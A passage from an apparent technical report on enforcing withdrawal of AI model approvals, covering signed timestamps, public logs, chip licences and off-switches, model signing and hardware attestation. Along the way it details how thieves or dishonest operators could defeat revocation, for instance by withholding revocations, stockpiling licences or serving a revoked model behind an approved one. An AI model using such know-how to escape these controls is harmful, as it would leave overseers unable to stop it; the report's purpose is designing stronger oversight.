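| Approvals file 41 with snapshot 108 | The snapshot lists version 42 |
| Snapshot 107 with timestamp 9,001 | Its hash differs from the one in the timestamp |
| Timestamp 8,990, which leads to an older snapshot | The host has already stored timestamp 9,000 |
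| Timestamp 9,000 again, or nothing at all | Timestamp 9,000 soon expires |

The last defence alone does not protect a serving host. In the framework's step-by-step procedure, if a timestamp has the same version as the stored one, the client treats this as no change and stops without an error before it reaches the expiry test. That is enough for a program that only checks whether there is something to install, but a host serving a model should also test the expiry date of its stored timestamp before each request.

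The framework also leaves each application to decide how to respond to a suspected freeze. An updater can reasonably show a warning and leave the installed program running, but a host that does the same fails open, meaning it keeps serving a model whose approval may have been revoked.

A stolen timestamp key is also more serious for model approvals than for software updates. The specification calls the risk minimal, which is fair for software because the thief still cannot make a computer install a malicious program. But to keep a revoked model running, a thief only needs the fleet to keep accepting the old list. With the timestamp key and control of the network, the thief can keep certifying the old snapshot until it expires. If that takes a day, the fleet could answer 172.8 million requests in that time. Replacing the stolen key doesn't shorten this period, because the thief can withhold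 the root file that names the new key. Snapshots for a dangerous model should therefore expire within hours or less, even though somebody then has to sign them more often.

Keeping the approvals key in a safe adds to d, because the approver must fetch the key before withdrawing a model. A registry could keep a second key online that can only remove models. A thief with that key could interrupt the service but could not approve anything.

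*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a post from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls this constant re-signing, or "heartbeats", by far the most controversial part of the framework, because it addresses a narrow threat. The objection may be right for an ordinary program, whose user wants the update, but it is less persuasive for model approvals, where the person running the host may prefer the old list.

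The checks are also easy to get wrong in code. Cybersecurity Help, a database of software flaws, records that the framework's Go implementation handled rollback checks incorrectly, so an attacker could force clients to install older versions. Vulners' *CVE-2025-2888* describes the opposite fault in tough, another client, which stored the wrong timestamp after an attempted rollback and then refused the next genuine update until someone cleared its cache. In a model-serving fleet, that bug would block revocations.

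VMware describes a test for a subtler mistake, in which a client stops comparing version numbers against its stored timestamp once that timestamp has expired. The client must keep making the comparison because the expired file still records which versions it had already reached, even though the file no longer proves that anything is current.

### What a public log adds

None of these defences helps if the registry itself is dishonest, or if an intruder controls its keys. Either could show a regulator a list without the withdrawn model and send the hosts one that still includes it, both correctly signed. Either could also backdate a withdrawal to make a slow response look prompt.

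A public append-only log makes such lies detectable. The log keeps a hash computed over all its entries, so altering an old entry changes the hash. Independent witnesses sign each new hash. If hosts accept only logged approvals, the regulator can see every approval a registry gives them. A bad approval can still take effect, but the log keeps a record of it.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) uses a log to decide which records to trust after a key has been revoked. When an AI agent calls a service, the service signs a receipt describing the call, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The owner can then find out what the agent did without trusting the agent or the company running it. To verify a receipt, the owner looks up the service's key in a signed registry and may cache that registry for up to 24 hours.

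If a thief steals a service's key, the registry revokes the key and publishes the time of revocation. Owners reject any receipt that entered the log at or after that time. They ignore the time the service writes on the receipt, because a thief could write any date there but can't choose when the log accepts an entry. A forged receipt dated last month therefore still fails if it entered the log after the revocation.

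Receipts logged before a key is revoked stay valid, so replacing the key doesn't invalidate years of genuine records. But forgeries logged between the key's theft and its revocation also stay valid. Setting an earlier revocation time would reject them, along with any genuine receipts logged in the same period.

The 24-hour cache creates a separate problem, because an owner who fetched the registry just before the revocation may keep accepting new forgeries for a day. The log shows when those receipts arrived, so the owner can recheck and reject them after the next fetch. The delay is therefore mostly an inconvenience for audits. It would be more serious for a host that used the same cache to decide whether to run a model, because the host could not take back the answers it had already sent.

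A log can also withhold information. Figuera points out that if a log holds twenty matching receipts and returns ten, all ten will pass every check, and the owner won't know the others exist. In the same way, a log could return a model's approval and leave out its withdrawal. Owners could download the entire log, query several independent logs, or require a signed statement that the results are complete, but the first version of the design guarantees none of these options.

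Figuera calls the registry a stopgap and says that no service has adopted the protocol. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop with a simulated log. The cryptography is therefore fast, but the test gives little evidence of how well the revocation rule would work in use.

### The gap between check and use

Even a genuine, current approval may not cover the system that is now running. An approver might allow a model to run with version 3 of a safety filter, and the operator might then install version 4. A revocation check would still pass, even though nobody has approved the model with the new filter.

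*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* sets two separate conditions for using a permission. The approver must not have withdrawn it, and its target must still be at the version the approver saw. In one example, a coding agent asks to overwrite a file. While its request waits, a second agent gets permission and changes the same file. The first agent's permission then comes through. The software correctly confirms that the permission matches the agent, file and operation, but it doesn't check whether the file has changed, so the old edit overwrites the newer one.

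The researchers ran eight live trials, and only one reached this exact situation, where the overwrite went through. They also constructed 300 test cases. Software that compared the file's revision with the approved one blocked all 160 outdated edits and allowed all 140 valid ones, while software without the comparison allowed all 300. Comparing revision numbers always detects a changed number, so these results confirm that the check works as designed but don't show how often the problem arises in practice.

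An expiry period can't replace the comparison, because a short one rejects edits that a person took time to review, and a long one allows edits to files that changed a minute ago.

Like a revocation check, the comparison protects the write only if both form one atomic (indivisible) step. Otherwise another change may land in between.

A host could lock its approval record for a few milliseconds, confirm that the approval stands and matches the running model and filter, and release a piece of text before unlocking it. A revocation that arrives during those milliseconds applies to the next piece. However, the lock covers only the host's own copy of the record. If the registry revoked the model a minute ago and the host hasn't received the revocation, the host will still release text under the out-of-date approval.

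The paper's main case is a related gap in vLLM, software for serving language models. When a load of saved data into a shared cache was interrupted, vLLM recorded the failure. Under one recovery setting, however, the cache index still listed the part that had never been written. A second customer's request then used that part, and in all ten runs the model produced a tool call naming the first customer. The experiment did not carry out the calls. A revocation could fail in the same way if one part of the serving software recorded it while another kept using the revoked model.

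### Who should decide how fresh is fresh enough

Whoever chooses the expiry date decides how long an attacker can withhold a revocation. Computer scientists argued over this choice for digital certificates long before it arose for AI models. A certificate is a statement about a key, such as that a certain public key belongs to Alice Smith. An issuer signs it, Alice presents it, and Bob decides whether to accept it.

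In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), Rivest argued that whoever accepts a certificate should set the limit on how old the evidence of its validity may be, because they bear the risk if it is wrong. An electronic badge checker at the door of a sensitive room might want proof of employment no more than a day old, which it can't get if the company publishes its list of revoked certificates once a week. Rivest concluded that issuing lists on a fixed schedule is wrong in principle. He wanted the certificate holder to fetch a recent certificate and present it to the accepting party, who would check online only when they needed complete certainty.

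In *A response to “can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”*, McDaniel and Rubin (2001) replied that some of these objections came from Rivest's assumptions about how people would use certificates, not from revocation lists themselves. They analysed three settings and found lists the most efficient method in some of them. They also proposed "revocation on demand", which uses lists but provides timely information.

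The reply weakens Rivest's conclusion more than the principle behind it. The obstacle was that lists came out on the issuer's timetable. If Bob can fetch a new list whenever he wants one, he can set his own limit even though the information still comes as a list.

Issuers still have much of the control over how long a certificate or status reply stays valid. According to APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), the issuer and the certificate's holder usually agree on its end date, without the party who later checks it. *Clarification for a question about OCSP caching from Nick (Cloudflare)*, a message to an internet standards mailing list, asks whether cost was the reason the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt kept its status replies valid for seven days. The writer expected minutes or hours, since a client holding such a reply can't see a revocation until the reply expires.

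Rivest gave Bob the choice because Bob, who does the checking, suffers from a mistake. For AI models, the operator of the host does the checking, but a revoked model may mostly harm its users or people who have never heard of it. An operator that pays for every check and bears little of the harm will check too rarely.

In the earlier cost formula, with syncs at one cent each, one revocation a month and harm of $1 a second, the best sync interval was 228 seconds. If the operator bears only 1% of the harm, the operator's cheapest interval is ten times as long, about 38 minutes. Each month, the longer interval would save the operator about $102 on syncs but increase the total expected harm by about $1,025.

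Customers could protect themselves by following Rivest's suggestion that whoever wants to be trusted should supply the evidence. The host would attach the registry's latest signed timestamp to each answer, and the customer's gateway would reject any answer whose timestamp was more than, say, a minute old. The operator would then have to meet a limit set by the customer. This would not prove which model had produced the answer, and it would not protect a hospital if someone else used the model to attack its computers.

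Only the approver can set a limit, on behalf of people outside the transaction, on how long an approval counts as current. The expiry date in the signed timestamp is a practical way to do this, because the operator can't extend it, but the operator and its customers can still set stricter limits. Rivest also proposed certificates that the issuer guarantees are good for a set period, after which they are only probably good. A one-day guarantee would avoid many lookups for a low-risk model. It would be a mistake for a model with serious hacking ability, because the approver would be promising not to withdraw the model that day, whatever anyone discovered about it.

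McDaniel and Rubin's point that the best method depends on the setting also applies here. A company with a hundred low-risk models can cover them all with one list and check every request only for the few models that could quickly do great harm. The approver's incentives are also imperfect. If it pays for neither the lookups nor the outages, it may set the time limit so short that a brief registry failure shuts down models that nobody had reason to stop.

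## Designs for chips that stop without a current approval

An operator who controls a host can delete any approval check that runs in the host's software. Several researchers have therefore proposed putting the check in the AI chip itself, which would stop working unless its owner kept obtaining fresh permission. So far they have produced only designs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives hardware-based controls on chip use its lowest readiness grade, meaning that no working prototype exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which surveys 20 mechanisms, reaches the same conclusion about built-in off-switches.

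Some of the parts already exist. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip, checks its firmware (the chip's built-in software) before starting and protects against reverting to older versions. But nobody has yet demonstrated an AI chip that reliably stops when its owner is determined to keep it running.

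### Permission for a chip and permission for a model

A licence could cover one kind of work, such as a very large training run, or any use of the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which the researcher James Petrie co-wrote, notes that a licence for general use is in effect a remote off-switch, since the chip stops when the authority stops renewing the licence. Both of Petrie's detailed designs license general use, so a licensed chip would run any model its owner loaded, approved or not.

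A regulator cannot use chip licences to withdraw one model without also stopping every other program on the same chips. If a hospital runs a revoked chatbot on the same chips as an approved program that reads X-rays, withholding the licences would stop both. The regulator could instead order the hospital to delete the chatbot and threaten to withhold licences if it refuses, but someone would still have to check whether the hospital had complied.

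All these designs use permission that expires, because a message telling the chip to stop might never arrive. The owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the message, or the chip could be in an unknown place with no internet connection. Pushed revocation needs a timer for the same reason, but here the person blocking the message may own the machine.

### A licence delivered as a file

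*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence system that a manufacturer could add to existing chips with a firmware update. Each licence is a small file containing one chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the firmware holds the matching public key. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last almost six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second.

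When the chip starts up or uses up its licence, it looks in its memory for a new one. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any the chip has already used, that the cycle allowance is reasonable and that the signature is genuine. If so, it records the number, adds the cycles to its meter and works normally until the meter counts down to zero, when it stops and looks again. If it finds no licence, it reports an error and does no computation until the owner supplies one. Researchers call this offline licensing because the owner can request licences by email and carry them to a machine with no network connection.

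The licence file includes the chip's identity so that one licence can't unlock thousands of chips, and a licence number so that it can't be reused. The number helps only if the owner can't erase the chip's record of it. Petrie suggests keeping the record in fuses, tiny components that the chip can burn but never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare, which limits how often its licence can be renewed and therefore how quickly a regulator could stop it. With 100 spare fuses and one burned for each licence, a chip that runs continuously for five years needs licences lasting about 18 days each. Daily licences would take more than 1,800 fuses.

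Turning the chip off also wastes the rest of the current licence, because saving the balance would require secure, rewritable memory. An operator whose power fails one day into an 18-day licence loses the remaining 17 days and must use another licence. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes that the chip send a new request containing random data at every start-up, which the regulator signs and returns.

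Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, but conceded that manufacturers publish too little about their chips for a reliable estimate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for national AI security policy, also argues that firmware updates could let chips check their surroundings and lock themselves if someone tampers with them, without physical redesign. Firmware may be enough for the basic function, but Petrie acknowledges that a firmware lock would remain open to physical attack. Such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat across thousands of chips. A flaw in any signed version of the firmware could also last indefinitely, because an owner who wants to exploit it can decline to install the fix.

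### An off-switch spread across the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small locks, called security blocks, into each new chip to make physical attack much harder. Each block does a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits, and repeat the work for each chip.

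Each block generates a nonce, a random number that prevents old licences from being reused, and the chip's owner sends the nonces to the authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce and returns it. If the signature is genuine, the block increases its allowance by a set amount. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and the block stops working when it reaches zero. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip powers on, so restarting the chip cannot restore an old allowance. The block stores only the authoriser's public key, so it holds no secret for an attacker to extract.

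The blocks would take up little of the chip. Most of each block is a circuit for checking signatures, and a compact one needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use about 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie bases these figures on published circuits and has not built a chip.

Signing the licences could be harder than fitting the blocks. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which would require two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. With 10,000 blocks per chip, it would be ten times as many. A key used that often cannot be kept in a safe. One signature might cover all of a chip's nonces, but then each block would have to check that its own nonce was among them. The nonces also have to leave the building. Petrie puts them at only about 10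 kilobytes, but the operator of a data centre deliberately cut off from the internet may worry about what else could leave with them.

Deployment would be slow even if the design worked. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop controls of this type, and that it would take another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. If work began at the end of 2026, a regulator would not have broad coverage until about 2032 at the earliest.

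### How long a revoked model could keep running

A chip stops mid-task when its allowance runs out, so r, the time for in-flight work to finish, is close to zero. The revocation delay therefore depends almost entirely on how much allowance the chip already has.

For the embedded off-switch, Petrie suggests licences that last for days. If the network fails, the owner then has time to restore it, use a satellite link or carry the nonces and licences back and forth by hand. This is sensible, because a missed renewal would stop everything on the chip, including work nobody objects to. But a three-day licence takes 864 times as long to lapse as the five-minute approval in the earlier example. A chip licence is therefore better as a backstop against an operator who ignores a revocation than as the usual way to deliver a revocation.

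Even "three days" is ambiguous when the allowance counts operations. Suppose a licence permits as many operations as the chip can perform in 24 hours at full load. At 10% load, it lasts ten days. More generally, if a licence lasts H hours at full load, the chip runs at a fraction u of full load, and the owner has s unused licences in store, the longest delay after publication is

(s + 1)H/u.

With seven daily licences stored, the chip can run for eight days at full load or 80 days at 10% load. A chip that stays switched on but idle can keep its allowance indefinitely.

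If four requests a second is full load for a host in the example fleet, a daily licence covers 345,600 answers per host and 172.8 million across the fleet, whether the hosts produce them in one day or ten. If each host has seven more licences stored, the total is about 1.4 billion. Like Parakhin's operation-limited credentials, the meter limits how much a revoked model can do but not when.

Petrie's firmware design deliberately has chips stockpile several licences if possible, so that work does not stop each time one runs out. But an owner who expects a revocation could save licences to use after it. Petrie proposes that, before issuing more licences, the regulator ask for a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its old ones. The regulator would then know the largest possible stock and could include it in the promised delay.

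The embedded off-switch ties each licence to a nonce, so an owner cannot stockpile general-purpose licences. However, each valid licence adds to the allowance counter inside the block, and Petrie's design sets no maximum. An owner could therefore accumulate months of permission by repeatedly requesting licences, as long as the power stayed on. Capping the counter would prevent this with a very small change to the design.

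A chip meant to enforce the withdrawal of a model has to stop completely when its licence runs out. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip slows to 1% of its normal performance. This would ruin most large training runs by making them take a hundred times as long. But if serving slowed in proportion, the example fleet would still answer 20 requests a second, or 1.7 million a day, indefinitely.

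### What the meter should count

The choice of meter determines whether a licence limits work, running time or calendar time.

| Meter | When the allowance falls | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | While the chip calculates | The amount of computation | Light use stretches the delay |
| Clock cycles | While the chip's clock runs, even if the chip is idle | Roughly, hours switched on | A slower clock stretches the delay |
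| Time | Continuously | The date by which the chip stops | The chip needs a clock its owner cannot alter |

Petrie meters the firmware licence in clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track hours of use. A chip probably has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could meter, including energy, data sent between chips and data moved to and from memory. Metering memory traffic may suit serving better than metering arithmetic, because a chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly as it generates text.

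A licence that limits operations also allows more answers from some models than from others. If a small model needs a tenth as many operations per answer as a large one, the same licence covers ten times as many answers. A regulator who wants to limit answers would have to know which model the chip was running, and could not learn that from a general licence.

The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter but the weakest against a hostile owner, because they were designed for debugging and can be accessed through firmware. Extra meters help only if a discrepancy has consequences, and Petrie suggests that the chip should discard the rest of its licence when one occurs.

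A time limit gives a regulator the clearest guarantee, but enforcing one normally requires a protected clock with its own battery. The embedded off-switch could do without the battery because its allowance disappears when the power goes off. Each block could use a small timing circuit to start a countdown when it issued a nonce, and stop when either the countdown or the operation allowance ran out. With a three-day countdown and a one-day allowance, a lightly used chip would stop after three days instead of ten. Licences requested early would also expire, so stockpiling them would be much less useful. Nobody has tested this combination, and the timing circuit would need protection against an owner who tried to slow it down.

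### Letting a chip run only approved models

To enforce a model's approval directly, the chip would have to recognise the model. Petrie mentions licences for specific model weights only as future work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists offline licensing and "model locking" as separate mechanisms.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers chips that run only approved models as one way to enforce an international halt to the most advanced AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how governments could carry out such a halt. The chips would be meant to keep AI models from doing the banned research themselves. An authority could decide which models may run by using an allowlist, a blocklist or a rule such as a maximum model size.

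Scher favours an allowlist because testers cannot reliably show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This reason would hold even if nobody could evade a blocklist by changing a model's digest. But the same uncertainty affects models on the allowlist. Developers could filter a model's training data, train it to refuse research tasks or test whether it can perform them. Scher says all these methods still have serious robustness problems.

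The approval has to cover both the model's weights and the program that serves them. The same program can often serve another model with the same structure and different weights, so a chip that checks only the program could still run a revoked model. If the chip checks only the weights, the operator can remove the safety filters around the model.

Checking the weights inside a chip is also harder than hashing a file. A large model may be split across several chips, and the split depends on how many chips the operator uses. The licence would need a digest for each piece in every permitted arrangement. The chip would also have to distinguish the weights from other data in its memory and detect whether the operator changed the weights after the check.

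A separate guard processor might be able to do this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al.) proposes placing one beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, where it could monitor the instructions and data going in and out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that such a processor could compare the contents of a chip's memory with the work its owner had declared. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a guard would slow it down. Operators might reject a guard for serving if the slowdown is too large, because users notice delays of a fraction of a second.

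Scher raises three objections to model allowlists on chips. Manufacturers keep much of their hardware and software secret, so outsiders would struggle to confirm that a chip was correctly reporting which model it was running. An allowlist would also have no effect on chips outside the monitoring system. Finally, the closest precedent has a poor record: digital rights management, which uses cryptography to stop people copying or playing films and software without permission. Scher ranks the idea last among five ways of monitoring declared chips, although he left the least promising mechanisms out of the paper.

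Unmonitored chips are an especially serious problem for serving, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, would exempt clusters with no more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with more than two trillion parameters at four bits per weight. An exemption limit chosen mainly to prevent large training runs would therefore still allow exempt clusters to serve very large models.

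The comparison with digital rights management fits models better than chips. Once somebody breaks the protection on a film, everyone can share the copy, and a stolen model can likewise spread and run on any chip without a lock. But breaking the lock on one chip does not automatically unlock another, and Petrie aims to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, not to protect every one. Chip locks could therefore work better against large operations than film protection does, but still fail to stop a small group with a copied model and a few unlocked chips.

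The draft treaty contains an allowlist, the "AI Technique Whitelist", but it covers training methods rather than which finished models a chip may serve. Training runs above 10²² operations could use only the listed techniques. A related draft, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, sets a cruder rule for chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Operators would have to switch them off, and inspectors or other approved means would confirm that they stayed off. This fail-closed rule needs no new kind of chip.

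### Who should control an off-switch

An off-switch in every AI chip creates a new way to cause an outage. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips that depended on them would stop permanently. If an attacker stole the keys, unauthorised chips could run without limit. Even without an attack, a design flaw could stop legitimate work. Petrie acknowledges these risks and recommends encrypted backups of the keys in several locations, secure hardware for storing them, different keys for different batches of chips, and the testing that manufacturers already apply to other circuits.

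Political objections are harder to answer with engineering. A country that imports its AI chips may not accept that a foreign government can disable them, and Ansari considers this a bigger obstacle than the technology. Licences also give the authority a great deal of discretion. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that an authority can refuse a licence to a particular owner, whereas a general rule is hard to use against one company because it applies to everyone. Scher warns that, without safeguards, mechanisms for verifying research restrictions could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

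Proponents reply that several parties could share control. Petrie suggests that a licence in the firmware design might need signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators. A thief would then have to steal several keys, and no regulator could issue licences alone.

Requiring several signatures gives only limited protection against abuse, because key holders can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If there are n key holders and each licence needs k signatures, any n − k + 1 of them can force a shutdown. Raising k therefore makes stolen keys less useful but lets a smaller group shut down the chips for political reasons. For example, if five governments hold keys and all five must sign, any one of them can shut down every chip. If only one must sign, a shutdown requires all five to refuse, but a thief can unlock every chip with one stolen key. If three must sign, a thief needs three keys,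 and any three governments can cause a shutdown.

A middle value of k may be a reasonable compromise, but it only spreads the power to stop chips among the key holders, without limiting their reasons for using it. They would still need rules on acceptable grounds for refusal, a way to appeal and a plan for a member that fails to reply. Ansari finds no prototype of multi-party control over training runs, a closely related idea, and rates its feasibility "speculative", the lowest rating.

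Supporters also argue that locks could make trade easier, because regulators who could stop a smuggled chip from working might let manufacturers sell to more customers. O'Gara and colleagues make this argument but accept that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing export controls. The benefit therefore depends on the chips proving secure in practice, which no one can assess until they exist.

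A general off-switch seems disproportionate for withdrawing a single model, because it gives an authority power over all the work on a chip in order to stop one program. The case for using one is stronger in an emergency where operators refuse to cooperate and the model could do enough damage to justify stopping everything else. If chips could recognise models, the authority would need less sweeping powers, but such chips are further from being built.

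### Chip-security legislation in the United States

The main US bill on chip security, the Chip Security Act, deals with smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would require location checks on advanced AI chips and reports from manufacturers about suspected diversion. It would also direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft.

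By November, the Senate had included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, the sponsors won the consent of the last congressional leader they needed to include it in the final defence package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that exported chips would need either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congress had not yet passed the package.

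Nvidia had resisted even chip tracking, and an industry group it belongs to had called the technology untested and possibly infeasible. But days before the December agreement, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls the company's new openness to export limits a notable shift.

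None of the provisions in these reports would make a chip stop without a licence or check which model it is running. Tracking could help a licensing authority decide whether to renew a chip's licence, since it would show whether the chip had left its approved location, but a chip in the approved location could still serve a revoked model. The Commerce Department's study of further safeguards could cover off-switches, but Congress would not be ordering manufacturers to build them.

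## Experiments on identifying the model being served

A dishonest host can ask the registry about an approved model, get a genuine and up-to-date reply, and then answer users with a revoked model. An approval check is therefore useful only with evidence that the digest in the query belongs to the weights producing the answers.

Hashing the operator's files is the easiest check, but it helps only if the operator is honest. Attestation shifts most of that trust to the chipmaker. An outsider can also test the model's answers or demand a mathematical proof of the computation behind them. These two methods require the least trust in the operator, but the tests are inconclusive and the proofs are slow.

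### Signing and hashing the files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a format for signing models. Suppose a model consists of two weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer. The signing software computes a digest for each file, lists the digests in a manifest and signs the manifest once. According to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, a signing library, each entry pairs a digest with the file's path, so an attacker cannot swap the contents of two listed files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that an envelope then combines the manifest and signature in one file, stored beside the model's files. An outer layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds the material a verifier needs to check the signature.

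A server that downloads the model checks the signature, recomputes the four digests from its own disk, and rejects the model if any digest differs from the manifest. Signing each file separately would allow a mix-and-match attack, such as combining an old configuration file with new weights. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests hashing portions of very large files separately and verifying the signature just before loading the model from disk into memory. The server must also refuse to load any file the manifest doesn't list, because comparing the listed digests would not reveal an extra file.

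The library's developers plan to store model cards, which are short descriptions of a model, in an unused part of the format. An approval recorded there would be only as recent as the signature, so the host would still have to look up the model's root digest in the registry.

### What a check at loading costs

Kliukovkin measured how much time hashing adds when a server fetches a model. The test machine had eight processor cores and a disk that transferred about 130 megabytes a second. The largest file was 140 gigabytes, the size of a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The files were mostly random data, which is a fair substitute for real weights because hashing time depends on a file's size, not its content.

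| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 seconds | 2,220.4 seconds |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

Hashing during the download adds almost no time, because the processor finishes each block before the next one arrives. Hashing afterwards adds nearly 20 minutes, or 53%, for the largest file, because the machine has to read all 140 gigabytes again. The second read ran at about 118 megabytes a second, close to the disk's limit, so the delay is mainly due to the slow disk. With much faster storage, the hash calculation could become the bottleneck. Kliukovkin did not time the signature check, which takes no longer for a large model than for a small one but may involve contacting outside services.

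An operator can check the model even earlier by packaging it as a container image, the standard bundle that the cluster software Kubernetes uses to deliver programs. The specification for a new server can then identify the model by its digest, and a checker can compare that digest with an allowlist before the server starts. If the specification gives only a storage bucket's address, an early check is much weaker because the contents may change before the download.

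The first load of a packaged 140-gigabyte model took 76.4 minutes, about twice as long as an ordinary download. Later starts on the same machine took 11.7 seconds because Kubernetes kept a copy, while the ordinary method downloaded the model again and took 40.7 minutes. When an operator has to replace a revoked model, a host with an approved substitute already in its cache could begin loading it within seconds. Loading a large model into AI chips would take additional time with either method, which the test did not measure.

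### What can change after the check

Kliukovkin's design treats the storage service and the network as untrusted but relies on the operator's instructions, the machine, the system software and every program running alongside the model server. It checks the files once, before the server starts. A malicious program with access to the same disk volume, or an administrator who can enter the server's environment, could alter them afterwards. Giving the model server read-only access reduces this risk but doesn't stop other programs from writing to the volume.

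If the model server crashes and restarts automatically, Kubernetes does not repeat the check, so altered files would load unverified. Kliukovkin leaves continuous rechecking for future work, though a separate Sigstore tool has a prototype mode that does it. On the test machine, each recheck of a 140-gigabyte model would take about 20 minutes. Rechecking would also cover only the files on disk, so an operator could keep the approved files there while running a revoked model in memory.

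The design also has a warning mode, which reports a failed check but starts the server anyway. Kliukovkin intends it for a short period while operators add signatures to existing models, and says that it does not guarantee integrity.

The proposal leaves freshness as an open question. To stop an attacker from substituting an older signed model, the policy can name the expected model and version as well as the signer. A server expecting version 5 would then reject version 4. But if the approver withdraws version 5, it will still pass both the signature check and the policy. The program that checks digests at start-up could also require an unexpired approval from the registry, which would stop a revoked model from starting but not affect one already running.

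### From a weight digest to a hardware signature

A regulator who doesn't trust the operator needs evidence from something the operator can't easily alter. Many recent processors offer a trusted execution environment, an isolated area with encrypted memory that the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. Some AI chips have a similar mode. Engineers call this approach confidential computing.

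When the environment starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. That software then loads the model, hashes its weights, and passes the digest and the verifier's nonce to the hardware. The chip signs a report containing the software's hash, the weight digest and the nonce. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), the verifier then checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the software's hash matches a trusted reference, and that the nonce is fresh. For model approvals, the verifier would also look up the weight digest in the registry.

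In this arrangement, the hardware attests only to the program, which in turn attests to the weights. If a flaw lets the program hash one file and load another, the report will have a genuine signature but a digest of the wrong file. Someone the verifier trusts therefore has to review the program.

A genuine report also doesn't show which server produced a customer's answers. An operator could keep one protected server for inspections and answer customers from an unprotected one running a revoked model. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the protected environment prevents this by creating its own encryption keys and including the public key in the signed report. Users encrypt their prompts with that key, so a different server cannot read them.

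### Linking an answer to an audit

Schnabl and colleagues designed a system to show users that the model answering them is the one an auditor tested, even if its developer keeps the weights secret. The developer sends the encrypted model to a protected environment, and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions and test program. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the digests of the model and the test to the result. When a server later loads a model, it compares the model's digest with the one in this record and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

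The design can also record that one model is a quantized copy of another. A protected environment performs the quantization and signs a statement containing both digests. A registry could use this statement to trace an unfamiliar digest to the original model, but not to determine whether the copy behaves like the original. The researchers suggest that a developer could audit the smaller copy as an approximation and serve the full model. That is a weak basis for approval if the two behave differently. In their tests, a 4-bit version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge benchmark and a 16-bit version scored 58.9%, although some of the gap arose because the two versions could take in different amounts of text.

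The prototype ran a 4-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on an ordinary processor in an Amazon enclave. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the baseline graphics processor (GPU). At those speeds, a 300-token answer would take nearly three minutes instead of 1.5 seconds. Each token cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside the enclave, not with the protected system.

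An audit record remains valid after the auditor changes their mind, because it describes a test that happened. The server already downloads the audit record before it loads a model, so it could fetch the current approval at the same time. It would then have to fetch the approval again regularly to detect a later withdrawal.

### Hashing the weights once

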